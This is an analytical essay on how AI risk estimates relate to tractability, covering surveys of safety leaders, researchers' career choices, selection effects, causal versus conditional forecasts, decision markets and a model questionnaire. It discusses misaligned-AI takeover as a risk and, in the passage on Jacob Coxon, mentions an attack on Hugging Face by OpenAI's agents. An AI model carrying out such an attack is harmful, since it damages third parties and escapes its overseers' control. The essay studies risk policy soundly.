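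The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) rejects that reply in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. In his example, God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the result in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but that doesn't make the stranger's offer more believable. The case for paying depends on the probability that it changes the result. Thornley thinks this probability is high enough in AI safety, because most readers are only about four steps removed from presidents and the heads of AI companies.

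His logical point is correct, although anyone's chance of averting the disaster still cannot exceed p(doom). The four steps are much weaker evidence, since being able to reach powerful people does not mean they will change what they do.

In the example at the start of this section, each extra worker had about a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. With eight billion people alive, that chance is worth about 8,000 lives in expectation. It also isn't obviously too small to act on. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million airline flights, yet people admire pilots who train for such emergencies.

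Airlines operate millions of flights, so their precautions reliably save lives overall, whereas a career in AI safety may well achieve nothing. One commenter on Thornley's post answers this worry by adding people's efforts together. If 10,000 people each lower the risk by one in a million, together they lower it by a percentage point, and it would be odd for all of them to refuse because each contribution is small. The argument works only if the combined reduction is large, and it would be zero if nobody could do anything about the danger.

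Another commenter says that people usually cite a high p(doom) when discussing what society should do. Thornley accepts that the argument is much safer in that context, because a government facing a large risk can probably do something about it. A person choosing a job can't assume that they can.

An individual's effort can also make things worse. According to a comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI governance, has said that almost all the interventions he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. A person deciding whether to act should therefore subtract their chance of causing the disaster from their chance of averting it, and the result can be negative no matter how high p(doom) is.

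## Career and funding choices

People's jobs and grants might suggest how much they think effort can achieve, since few would spend years on something they considered hopeless. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field, asked attendees how large the danger is and where more effort should go. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers.

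The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Respondents also rated whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The average was +0.78 for the danger that a person or group uses AI to seize power, but −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. When respondents chose up to three of 14 fields that most need significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical AI safety research. Advocacy, policy and US-China relations were picked much more often.

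### Why leaders might want less spent on misaligned AI

One explanation is that respondents think misaligned AI is dangerous but hard to do anything about. In memos for the meeting, attendees disagreed about how well alignment is going and whether getting AI systems to do alignment research is a real strategy or only a hope. But a respondent who thinks alignment is going well and one who thinks it is hopeless could both answer "less".

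Neglectedness is another possible explanation. One respondent considered all the problems extremely important and had mostly rated how neglected each one was. Another wanted less spent on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it. There was also broad agreement in the memos that the field is short of talented people rather than money. A respondent could therefore think technical research is very useful and still doubt that a larger budget would produce much more of it.

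The wording may matter as much as either of these. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, guessed that some attendees imagined the whole field growing and answered "more" to nearly everything, while others imagined dividing a fixed budget. The second group had to rate something lower, even if they thought all of it was worth doing.

The preference is also very slight. The average would have been −0.14 if eight of the 59 had answered "less" and everyone else had chosen the middle of the scale. The real answers were more divided. People who expect artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expect it later leaned towards fewer. The latter group also tended to give lower estimates of existential risk, so they may prefer fewer resources partly because they think the danger is smaller.

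The 15% who chose technical research is also weak evidence. If all 58 respondents had picked three fields at random, about twelve (21%) would have chosen technical research, compared with the roughly nine who did. Because each respondent picked only three fields, someone who ranked it fourth would not have chosen it.

Kulveit mainly criticised the choice of participants. He wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain set of ideas, had told them to read memos by prominent members of the same group, and had then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. Several popular memos argued for more work on human takeovers, which ranked first in the results. He estimated that the invitees represent perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject.

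The organisers accepted that they had selected people with similar beliefs. They also agreed that some memos and talks had stressed human takeovers, but replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people probably answered the survey before reading any. This is a fair reply about the memos, although the organisers admitted they didn't have full data on who had read what. The reply doesn't address how attendees were selected, which matters more for anyone who wants to know what the whole field thinks.

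### How funders and advisers decide

Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours both compare causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Coefficient Giving calls a cause tractable if there are clear ways for a funder to contribute to progress. 80,000 Hours also advises people to consider how well they would fit the work.

Judging tractability is much harder for AI than for most causes. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Coefficient Giving from 2019 to 2025, joined a team there that investigated the beliefs behind the organization's choice of causes. He remembers an early summary of the team's hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". These are all about the technology and its dangers, so a person could accept all four and still think that no grant would help. But this was one team's research agenda, and the staff who made grants may have judged tractability case by case.

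The team hoped to produce something like the public reports that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, publishes on malaria nets. Researchers can compare deaths in villages with and without nets, but funders of AI safety have no such comparison.

A grant is also a poor guide to how likely a funder thinks a project is to succeed. Coefficient Giving openly funds projects that will probably fail if it thinks success would do enough good. An outsider can't tell from an alignment grant whether Coefficient Giving expects a small benefit or hopes for an unlikely breakthrough.

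In 2023 Anthropic published a plan that allowed for three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. If safety is easy, existing training methods are mostly good enough, and the company can concentrate on other harms, such as misuse. If the difficulty is intermediate, catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work could prevent it. If safety is very hard or impossible, Anthropic said it would try to gather evidence of this and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

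Under this plan, technical research does the most good at the intermediate level. If superintelligence can't be made safe, more research won't solve the problem, but a halt could still save everyone. A funder who becomes more pessimistic about alignment therefore has reason to move money from technical research to policy. Some Summit respondents may have preferred advocacy for this reason, but the survey had no question about it.

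### Jacob Tsimerman and the eight million lives

Individuals sometimes explain their decisions more fully than organisations do. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and promptly announced he was leaving to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, reported that Tsimerman saw AI safety as the most important question of our time and an AI lab as the best place for him to work on it. In September, Tsimerman announced he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, an independent organisation near San Francisco.

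Timothy Gowers, an earlier Fields medallist, sits on the institute's scientific advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) gives two reasons for Tsimerman's decision. Tsimerman was very worried about AI, and he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing. The second reason made it easier to leave, so a colleague who had the same views on AI but expected to enjoy another thirty years of mathematics might have stayed.

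Gowers argues that the work is worthwhile if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, because this would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The figure is correct if the reduction is 0.1 percentage points. If the risk were 10% and they reduced it by 0.1% of its value, they would save only about 800,000 lives in expectation.

This calculation depends entirely on how much mathematicians might together reduce the risk, which Gowers supposes rather than estimates. It doesn't use P(doom). If 200 mathematicians contributed equally, each would still save about 40,000 lives in expectation.

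In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman says that nobody yet has the right ideas for making superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are comfortable with problems whose answers are unknown. This is a reason to think they could help, but it doesn't show how much. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term. He chose work he was well placed to do over an approach he thought would probably have a larger effect.

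### Leaving Anthropic and joining it

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but his statements are somewhat hopeful. He thinks that a response to AI risk is possible but that people aren't yet making it. In the post quoted in Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he said that warning shots, such as the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had made it more feasible for American labs to agree on a pace of development. He didn't think people were on track to prevent a global race, and said that stopping one might take a temporary ban on improving AI models. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) adds that he wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to start by agreeing on restrictions related to AI that improves itself, with international agreements perhaps to follow.

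He objected to where competition would lead. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it less likely that he was exaggerating AI's power for money, but it doesn't show how much good he expected his departure to do.

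By contrast, Carlsmith left the funder he worked for in late 2025 to join Anthropic, where he helps design the character of its Claude models. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's entire future, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would forbid every company, including Anthropic, from trying to build it. He joined because he thought it might be the best way for him to help, though he said he wasn't sure.

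The table gives only what each person has said, or what others report them saying.

| Person | On the danger | On what would reduce it | On their own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimerman, moved into AI safety | Very worried about it | A treaty would probably do far more than mathematics | Mathematicians are comfortable with problems like this |
| Coxon, left Anthropic | No other human activity is as dangerous | Limits agreed between companies, then between countries | Gave no estimate |
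| Evan Hubinger, stayed at Anthropic | More than 10% within a decade | No plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Gave no estimate |
| Carlsmith, joined Anthropic | At least 10% | Global restraint until people understand how to build it safely | Possibly the best way for him to help |

Coxon and Carlsmith largely agree about the danger and the need for coordination, but Coxon left Anthropic and Carlsmith joined it. They seem to disagree more about whether someone who wants restraint should work at a company that is racing. Carlsmith argues that companies can promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger or supporting regulation. He also thinks Anthropic is good for the world on balance, though he is less sure of this than he would like.

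Hubinger's case is harder to interpret. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes his belief that Anthropic is trying its best, which is a judgment about the company's effort. He may also think his own research substantially lowers the risk, but he doesn't mention this in his post.

Coxon's resignation may have reduced the risk by drawing attention to it. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development. But Sanders had already called for AI safeguards, so it is unclear whether he would have promised the bill if Coxon had stayed.

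### What 1,171 signatures show

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back work with other countries on ways, both technical and institutional, to control how fast automated AI development goes.

The letter says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A signatory can therefore think that a slowdown by their own employer could achieve little but a collective one could achieve a lot. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers in the same position, who want governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field.

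The signatures don't show how dangerous the signatories think AI is, because the letter says only that there is a "real risk" of losing control and that society "may need" time. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 80% could both sign it, just as both could agree with the same survey statement.

Some signatories gave clearer reasons in comments. Leo Gao, of OpenAI, wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive, but he doesn't say whether slowing it would be enough. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he believes the letter helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. The website has 76 such comments, so at least 1,095 signatories gave no reason there.

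### Protection motivation theory

Health psychologists have long asked why some people act on a danger they know about and others don't. In protection motivation theory, which Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975, the decision depends on two kinds of judgment, described in *Personal protective behaviors in response to COVID-19*. In threat appraisal, people judge how likely they are to be harmed and how bad the harm would be, and they feel more or less afraid. In coping appraisal, they judge whether a recommended response works (response efficacy), whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy) and what they would have to give up to do so.

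P(doom) belongs to the first kind of judgment. Response efficacy is similar to preventable risk, and self-efficacy to what one person can contribute.

In an early experiment, *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, 153 student smokers read made-up educational essays. The essays varied in how probable and serious they made the health effects of smoking sound, and in how helpful and easy they made quitting sound. Students were more likely to say they intended to stop if their essay described the harm as probable, and also if it described quitting as effective. Believing that they could quit also affected their intentions, and changed how much the other two beliefs mattered.

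During the pandemic, researchers used the theory to study precautions such as wearing masks. *Meta-analysis on application of Protection Motivation Theory in preventive behaviors against COVID-19* pools their results:

| Belief | Link with taking precautions |
|---|---|
| I am able to take the precaution | 0.270 |
| The precaution works | 0.251 |
| COVID-19 would be serious for me | 0.197 |
| I am likely to catch it | 0.160 |
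| The precaution is costly or inconvenient | −0.074 |

The two coping beliefs predicted precautions best, and the perceived likelihood of harm, the closest to p(doom), had the weakest of the four positive links. None of the links is strong, though, and the gap between 0.270 and 0.160 is modest. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who already wear masks may persuade themselves that masks work. Experiments with frightening messages avoid this problem, and in these too, a message changes behaviour more when it includes a statement that the recommended action works. People still respond to the threat in those experiments.

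No study seems to have used the theory to explain who goes into AI safety, and existing results may not apply to that choice. A smoker who quits mainly protects themselves, whereas an AI safety researcher shares any benefit with eight billion others and hardly changes their own chance of dying. Changing career also demands far more than wearing a mask, since it can require years of training and lost income. A safety job may offer good pay, interesting problems and status, which could attract people who never thought much about the risk.

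If the theory did apply, Hubinger's warning might discourage the people it frightens, because he describes a large threat and says that nobody has a plan. But a talented researcher might also see the lack of a plan so far as a reason to work on the problem. Nobody has measured which reaction is more common.

### Who ends up in the field

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers all agree on how dangerous AI is. Three hundred think a large safety programme would remove half the risk, and 700 think it would remove 2%. If 20% of the hopeful researchers and 2% of the doubtful ones go into safety work, the field will have 60 hopeful members and 14 doubtful ones.

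| | All researchers | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Share who think the programme would remove half the risk | 30% | 81% |
| Average share of the risk they expect it to remove | 16% | 41% |

A survey of the safety field would find far more optimism about tractability than there is among researchers as a whole, even if everyone answered honestly. If people who lose hope also leave the field, the gap will grow. Estimates of the danger can be skewed in the same way, since people who think AI is harmless have little reason to work on its risks. One commenter on the Summit survey made this point about its high estimates, and added that people who expect artificial general intelligence to be far off are less likely to become AI safety leaders.

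Selection can also create a false link between the two judgments. Suppose researchers put the risk at either 5% or 50% and think safety work would remove either 2% or 20% of it, with all four combinations equally common. Each person joins the field only if they expect the work to lower the risk by at least one percentage point. Those who put the risk at 5% and think the work would remove 2% of it stay out, because they expect a reduction of only 0.1 points. The other three types join.

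Within the field, everyone who puts the risk at 5% thinks that safety work would remove 20% of it. Of those who put the risk at 50%, half think safety work would remove 2% of it and half think 20%, for an average of 11%. Someone who surveyed only the field would find that the people most worried about AI are the most pessimistic about reducing the risk, although the two beliefs are unrelated among researchers in general.

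Nobody knows how strong these effects are in AI safety. To find out, researchers would need to record people's beliefs before they chose a job and then see who joined the field. No such data seem to exist, so it is only a guess that a high p(doom) or a belief in tractability draws people in. The Summit survey can't test either guess, because its respondents had already joined.

### Motivated reasoning

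People may also change their beliefs to suit their choices. Gowers admits that he used to resist thinking about extinction from AI because he feared the moral responsibilities it might bring. He asks how he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% risk within five years and made no great effort to reduce it. He had once similarly avoided reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because he had heard that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian.

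Gowers avoided the question of how large the risk is. A person can also escape the same duty by deciding that nothing can be done, and someone with a well-paid job building AI may find either belief convenient. Similarly, Coxon told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China can help justify pushing ahead. A researcher who is sure that rivals will never slow down can avoid asking whether their own company should.

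The pressure can also work in the other direction. A person who has given up a career in mathematics or finance for AI safety will want to believe the work helps. A charity that raises money to prevent a catastrophe has reason to describe the danger as large and preventable, since donors are unlikely to pay for anything else. Sceptics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful, although Coxon insists that people at these companies are sincerely afraid.

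Almost everyone with an informed opinion on AI risk has a motive for holding it, but that doesn't make the opinion false. Carlsmith worries that his new colleagues, his salary and his shares in Anthropic could distort his views. He plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company and to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or the shares lost value. He published many of his main views on AI risk before he joined, so in a few years readers could check whether his estimates have moved closer to his colleagues'. It would be hard to tell whether the shares, the company or new evidence caused any change.

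## Why a conditional forecast is not an estimate of effect

People choosing a career or a grant need to know how much a response, such as a treaty, would lower the risk. They might ask an expert how likely a catastrophe is if governments sign a treaty and how likely it is if they don't, but the expert can interpret "if" in two ways. The expert can imagine learning in 2032 that governments have signed a treaty, and consider what sort of world would have led to that. Or the expert can take the world as it is, imagine that someone imposes a treaty on it, and consider what would change.

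The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave these two questions different notations. If C is a catastrophe and T is a treaty, P(C | T) is the probability of catastrophe given that we learn governments have signed, and P(C | do(T)) is the probability if someone brings the treaty about regardless of other conditions. A conditional forecast normally estimates P(C | T), but someone who wants to know what a treaty would achieve needs P(C | do(T)).

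*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013), which Pearl co-wrote, illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler. A person who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but a person who turns it on learns nothing about the weather. In Pearl's diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and do() represents turning the sprinkler on by deleting the arrow from the season to the sprinkler and keeping the others.

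The two probabilities can differ greatly. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of this, using a case where one hidden factor always produces both events and neither affects the other. If the factor has a 30% chance of being present, learning that governments signed the treaty would raise the probability of catastrophe to 100%, but making them sign would leave it at 30%.

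### A treaty that looks harmful

In a less extreme example, there is a 30% chance of a warning incident, such as a serious accident caused by an AI system, and an incident is a sign that the world is more dangerous than people thought. Governments sign a treaty with 60% probability after an incident and 10% otherwise. The treaty always halves the risk, from 50% to 25% after an incident and from 10% to 5% if there hasn't been one. Out of 2,000 possible futures, the expected numbers are:

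| | Futures | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, treaty | 360 | 90 | 25% |
| Incident, no treaty | 240 | 120 | 50% |
| No incident, treaty | 140 | 7 | 5% |
| No incident, no treaty | 1,260 | 126 | 10% |

Governments sign the treaty in 500 futures, and 97 of those (19.4%) end in catastrophe. They don't sign it in the other 1,500, and 246 of those (16.4%) end in catastrophe. An expert who reported both percentages accurately would seem to say that the treaty adds three percentage points of risk.

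The treaty looks harmful because governments mostly sign it after an incident, when the risk is already higher. An incident has happened in 72% of the futures with a treaty and 16% of those without. To find the treaty's effect, the expert has to keep the chance of an incident at 30% in both cases. The risk is then (0.3 × 25%) + (0.7 × 5%) = 11% if someone imposes the treaty, and (0.3 × 50%) + (0.7 × 10%) = 22% if someone blocks it.

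The simple formula for the expected outcome also fails here. With a default risk of 22%, a risk under the treaty of 11% and a 25% chance of a treaty, it gives 19.25%. The true figure is 343 catastrophes in 2,000 futures, or about 17.2%, because governments tend to sign in the futures where the treaty removes 25 points of risk rather than five. The timing also matters to a campaigner, because making a treaty ten points more likely after an incident would lower the overall risk by 0.75 points, but the same increase without an incident would lower it by only 0.35.

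The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. If governments sign treaties mainly when they already trust each other, and trust makes them more careful in other ways, anyone who reads a conditional forecast as the treaty's effect will credit the treaty with the benefits of trust. Experts in the biorisk and Delphi studies could have treated the safeguards they were told to assume as evidence about other conditions in the world, as forecasters seem to have done with the enforced pause.

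### Betting on decisions

The same problem affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, so a price of 20 cents suggests a probability of about 20%. A decision market has a set of contracts for each option, and traders get their money back on contracts for the options that the decision maker doesn't choose. Hanson calls government by such markets "futarchy".

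If traders accepted the assumptions in the treaty example, and expected someone to survive a catastrophe and pay them, a contract on catastrophe would cost 19.4 cents in the treaty market and 16.4 cents in the no-treaty market. A government that relied on these prices would reject the treaty, even though it halves the risk.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight made this objection in the 2025 post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. One example is a market on whether there will be a nuclear war if Donald Trump sends US forces to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of US and Russian forces fighting, but they would also take the order as a sign that Trump was willing to take other risks.

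Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily help. In another of Dynomight's examples, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People trade contracts that pay $1 for heads, and the organiser flips only the coin with the higher price. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they expect to learn which kind of coin it is before the market closes. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A instead, and they will get their money back. If B always lands heads, they will win a dollar. So before the news arrives, a contract on B is worth nearly a dollar. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, people bid B far above A.

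Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts the result but thinks people can avoid the problem. The bias arises only when the decision maker uses information that came out after traders set the price. Hanson would announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand and let insiders trade, so that prices reflect what the decision maker knows. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market could offer waiting as a third option at each step.

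This seems right, and it would work in the treaty example. Once everyone knows whether an incident has happened, the conditional forecasts are 25% and 50%, or 5% and 10%, and both pairs correctly show the treaty halving the risk. But those forecasts become available only just before governments decide. A funder choosing today whether to spend five years campaigning for a treaty must rely on forecasts made before the incident, which is the sequence Hanson warns against.

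### Leaving the choice to chance

Decision markets also give experts a reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market puts solar's chance of making a profit at two-thirds and wind's at two-fifths. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is a third. If the expert reports this honestly, the company picks wind and the expert earns nothing, because the expert improved only the solar forecast. If the expert also pretends that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar and pays for the improved forecast.

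In an earlier paper, *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues proved the main theoretical result, which is that a payment rule can make honesty the single most profitable choice for each forecast if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen, however bad it looks. If an option has no chance, nobody will see its results, so experts who disagree only about that option will expect the same payment for the same report. Dynomight proves a similar result for markets that cancel bets when the price is too low.

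The remedy is to choose partly at random and divide each payment by the chosen option's probability. An option with a 1% chance then pays a hundred times as much, which makes up for how rarely it is chosen. Randomising also solves the problem in the treaty example, because a coin toss doesn't depend on how dangerous the world is. But Chen and colleagues show that the organiser's largest possible loss grows without limit as an option's probability approaches zero. The decision maker must also sometimes choose an option with a worse forecast, an inefficiency that *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid.

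In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting only about 5% of the changes the market would otherwise have adopted. A commenter asks whether the bets would also have to depend on the decision being random. The treaty example suggests they would. Cancelling 5% of treaties at random would raise the forecast risk without a treaty only from 16.4% to about 16.8%, because in nearly all futures without a treaty, governments never meant to sign one. A market that paid out only after a random cancellation would forecast a 38.8% risk without a treaty, twice the 19.4% risk when governments go ahead with one.

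*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, also from the 2025 debate, concerns a scheme that cancels most markets and randomises the decisions in the rest. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news.) One reply points out that this works only for people who agree to take part. Someone who wants to know what would happen if Apple sued them can't make Apple decide by lottery. The difficulty is greater for an AI treaty, because several governments would have to agree to let chance decide whether they sign.

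Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, provided people treat their prices like observational statistics. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Trials suggest that the vitamin itself helps only a little. A conditional forecast about AI likewise gives a reason to look for an effect, and forecasters' written reasons may help show how much of the gap between forecasts with and without a policy comes from the policy itself.

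### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also change the risk it describes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the pandemic. Policymakers order social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. If the forecast is above 50%, distancing prevents the outbreak. If it is 50% or less, policymakers don't order distancing and the outbreak happens, so no forecast can be correct.

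When people respond more gradually, some forecast may still come true. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 30% if nobody reacts, and each percentage point in an expert's public forecast lowers it by half a point. A forecast of 30% then reduces the risk to 15%, but a forecast of 20% reduces it to 20% and so proves accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast that remains accurate after its announcement a fixed point. There can be several. In their example of a newspaper that predicts a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate, because readers who expect a run withdraw their money.

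In the AI example, critics might later call the expert who announced 30% an alarmist, even though 30% was the correct default risk and announcing it halved the danger. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that this effect helps explain why climate scientists often sound more dire in the media than in their papers. Experts have reason to announce the default risk if they want action and the fixed point if they want to be proved right, and listeners usually can't tell which of the two they are hearing.

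Rewarding accuracy doesn't solve this. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. In the AI example, if the expert's penalty is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the best-scoring forecast is 27.5%, although the risk would then be only about 16%. The higher forecast scores better because announcing it makes a catastrophe less likely, and rarer events are easier to predict.

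Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts instead. In their pandemic example, a forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, whatever policymakers then do. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and if nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. The treaty example breaks the second condition. Suppose a public warning makes governments 60% likely to sign even without an incident. A treaty is then no longer a sign of danger, and the correct conditional forecast changes from 19.4% to 11% with a treaty and from 16.4% to 22% without one. The warning doesn't change the risk if someone imposes the treaty, which is 11%, or the risk if someone blocks it, which is 22%.

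### Forecasting one's own choices

Some of these forecasters will also help shape the response. The head of an AI company who estimates the chance of a slowdown is partly predicting their own behaviour, and philosophers disagree about whether people can predict a choice they are still making.

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that people can't assign probabilities to their own actions while deciding between them, a view that Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz sets out and criticises one of their arguments, which treats a probability as a willingness to bet at certain odds. Suppose a diner choosing between red and white wine can buy a ticket for $9 that pays $10 if they order red. They can buy the ticket, order red and be sure of gaining a dollar. Whether they do so depends on how much they prefer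 white, so their choice to bet or not doesn't show how likely they thought they were to order red.

One possible reply is that betting only measures belief. A person can have a probability for their own choice even if offering a bet changes it, just as water has a temperature even if the thermometer heats it. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the claim that people must be irrational if they have such probabilities while deliberating. A diner who has ordered red wine on 19 of the last 20 visits certainly seems to have evidence about what they will order tonight.

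In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi answers that he and Spohn both claim unconditional probabilities for one's own options play no useful role in deciding between them. Neither thinks such probabilities are incoherent without further assumptions. Liu and Price defend a version of the original view by appealing to the "transparency" of a person's own mind. Roughly, a person who asks themselves whether they will do something answers by considering whether to do it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes the weaker thesis that even full information about a free agent won't always make their choice predictable. For example, an agent who hears the prediction might do the opposite.

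Levi's narrower claim is hard to deny, and it is enough to create a problem for p(doom). Suppose a chief executive thinks the risk is 20% if their company launches a new model and 8% if it holds back, and considers a launch 75% likely. Their expected outcome is 17%. An outsider may find that figure useful, but it shouldn't influence the executive, because the 75% is about their own decision and they can bring the risk down to 8% by not launching.

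If the company holds back, outsiders may suspect that it has found something alarming, so their forecast of the risk given a delay will be too high to show the delay's effect. The executive, as an insider, already knows what the company has found and can more easily separate that effect from what the decision to delay suggests about the risk.

Surveys of insiders raise the same problem. Suppose a thousand employees of AI companies each give a slowdown a 5% chance because they expect the other 999 to do nothing. Their average would show only what they expect of one another, not what would happen if they all pushed for a slowdown. Yet it would look like expert evidence that a slowdown is out of reach.

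## Questionnaire designs that separate the two judgments

A better survey of those thousand employees would ask separately what they expect people to do and what they think would happen if people did it. The model questionnaire below has six questions and starts with four definitions:

- **Catastrophe:** AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period that ends by 31 December 2050.
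- **Baseline:** companies and governments keep the AI safety practices and laws they have on 1 July 2027 and add no others, whatever happens. AI research continues.
- **Package:** every country requires independent testers to examine the most capable AI models before anyone uses them, including the developer's own staff. Developers must stop using any model that fails, and inspectors have the access and money they need to check.
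- **Lottery:** a random draw that has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is.

| Judgment | Question |
|---|---|
| Expected outcome | Allowing for everything you expect people to do, how likely is the catastrophe? |
| Default risk | Suppose the lottery fixes the baseline in place from 1 July 2027 until the end of 2050. How likely is the catastrophe? |
| Risk under the package | Suppose the lottery instead puts the package into force for the same period. How likely is the catastrophe? |
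| Response probability | Without any lottery, how likely is it that practice still matches the baseline at the end of 2030, that the whole package is in force by then, or that something else has happened? If it is something else, how likely is the catastrophe? |
| Effect of marginal effort | Suppose the lottery gives an extra $100 million to people working to prevent the catastrophe. Out of a million futures, how many fewer (or more) would end in catastrophe? |
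| Own influence | Suppose you spent the next five years on whatever you think would lower the risk most, instead of what you would otherwise do. Out of a billion futures, how many fewer (or more) would end in catastrophe? |

The lottery stops respondents from treating the package as a clue to how dangerous AI has become. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) dealt with the same problem in *Reciprocal Scoring* when they asked skilled forecasters about COVID-19 policies. They told them to suppose that each policy started immediately, with everything else unchanged. If the policy started a year later, forecasters would also have to imagine how that year might go.

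Karger and colleagues compared each policy with an ordinary forecast, which already allows for some chance that the government adopts the policy. They also describe a version that adds a question about what happens without the policy, and the model questionnaire follows that version. The preventable risk is the default risk minus the risk under the package. Subtracting the risk under the package from the expected outcome shows how much further risk would fall if the package were certain to be adopted.

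A random half of the respondents could get a version of the marginal question that replaces the $100 million with 100 extra researchers, since the field may be shorter on people than on money. In the question about their own influence, respondents imagine making a specified choice, so they don't have to predict their own decision.

### An invented panel

Here are six invented respondents. The three chances in the fifth column are for the baseline, the package and something else.

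| Respondent | Stated expected outcome | Default risk | Risk under package | Chance of each future | Risk if something else | Calculated expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 34% | 40% | 10% | 60%, 10%, 30% | 30% | 34% |
| Jamal | 40% | 40% | 36% | 50%, 20%, 30% | 38% | 38.6% |
| Kenji | 10% | 40% | 4% | 10%, 70%, 20% | 15% | 9.8% |
| Lucia | 3% | 5% | 1% | 40%, 20%, 40% | 3% | 3.4% |
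| Marta | 2% | 2% | 1.8% | 50%, 10%, 40% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Nils | 25% | 20% | 5% | 30%, 40%, 30% | 12% | 11.6% |

The last column checks whether each person's answers fit together. Iris's answers give (60% × 40%) + (10% × 10%) + (30% × 30%) = 34%, which matches her stated figure. Nils's answers don't fit, because his expected outcome is higher than his default risk, which makes sense only if he thinks some likely responses would make things worse. An interviewer should ask him about it. Suppose Nils explains that 25% is the figure he has given in talks for years, and changes it to 12%.

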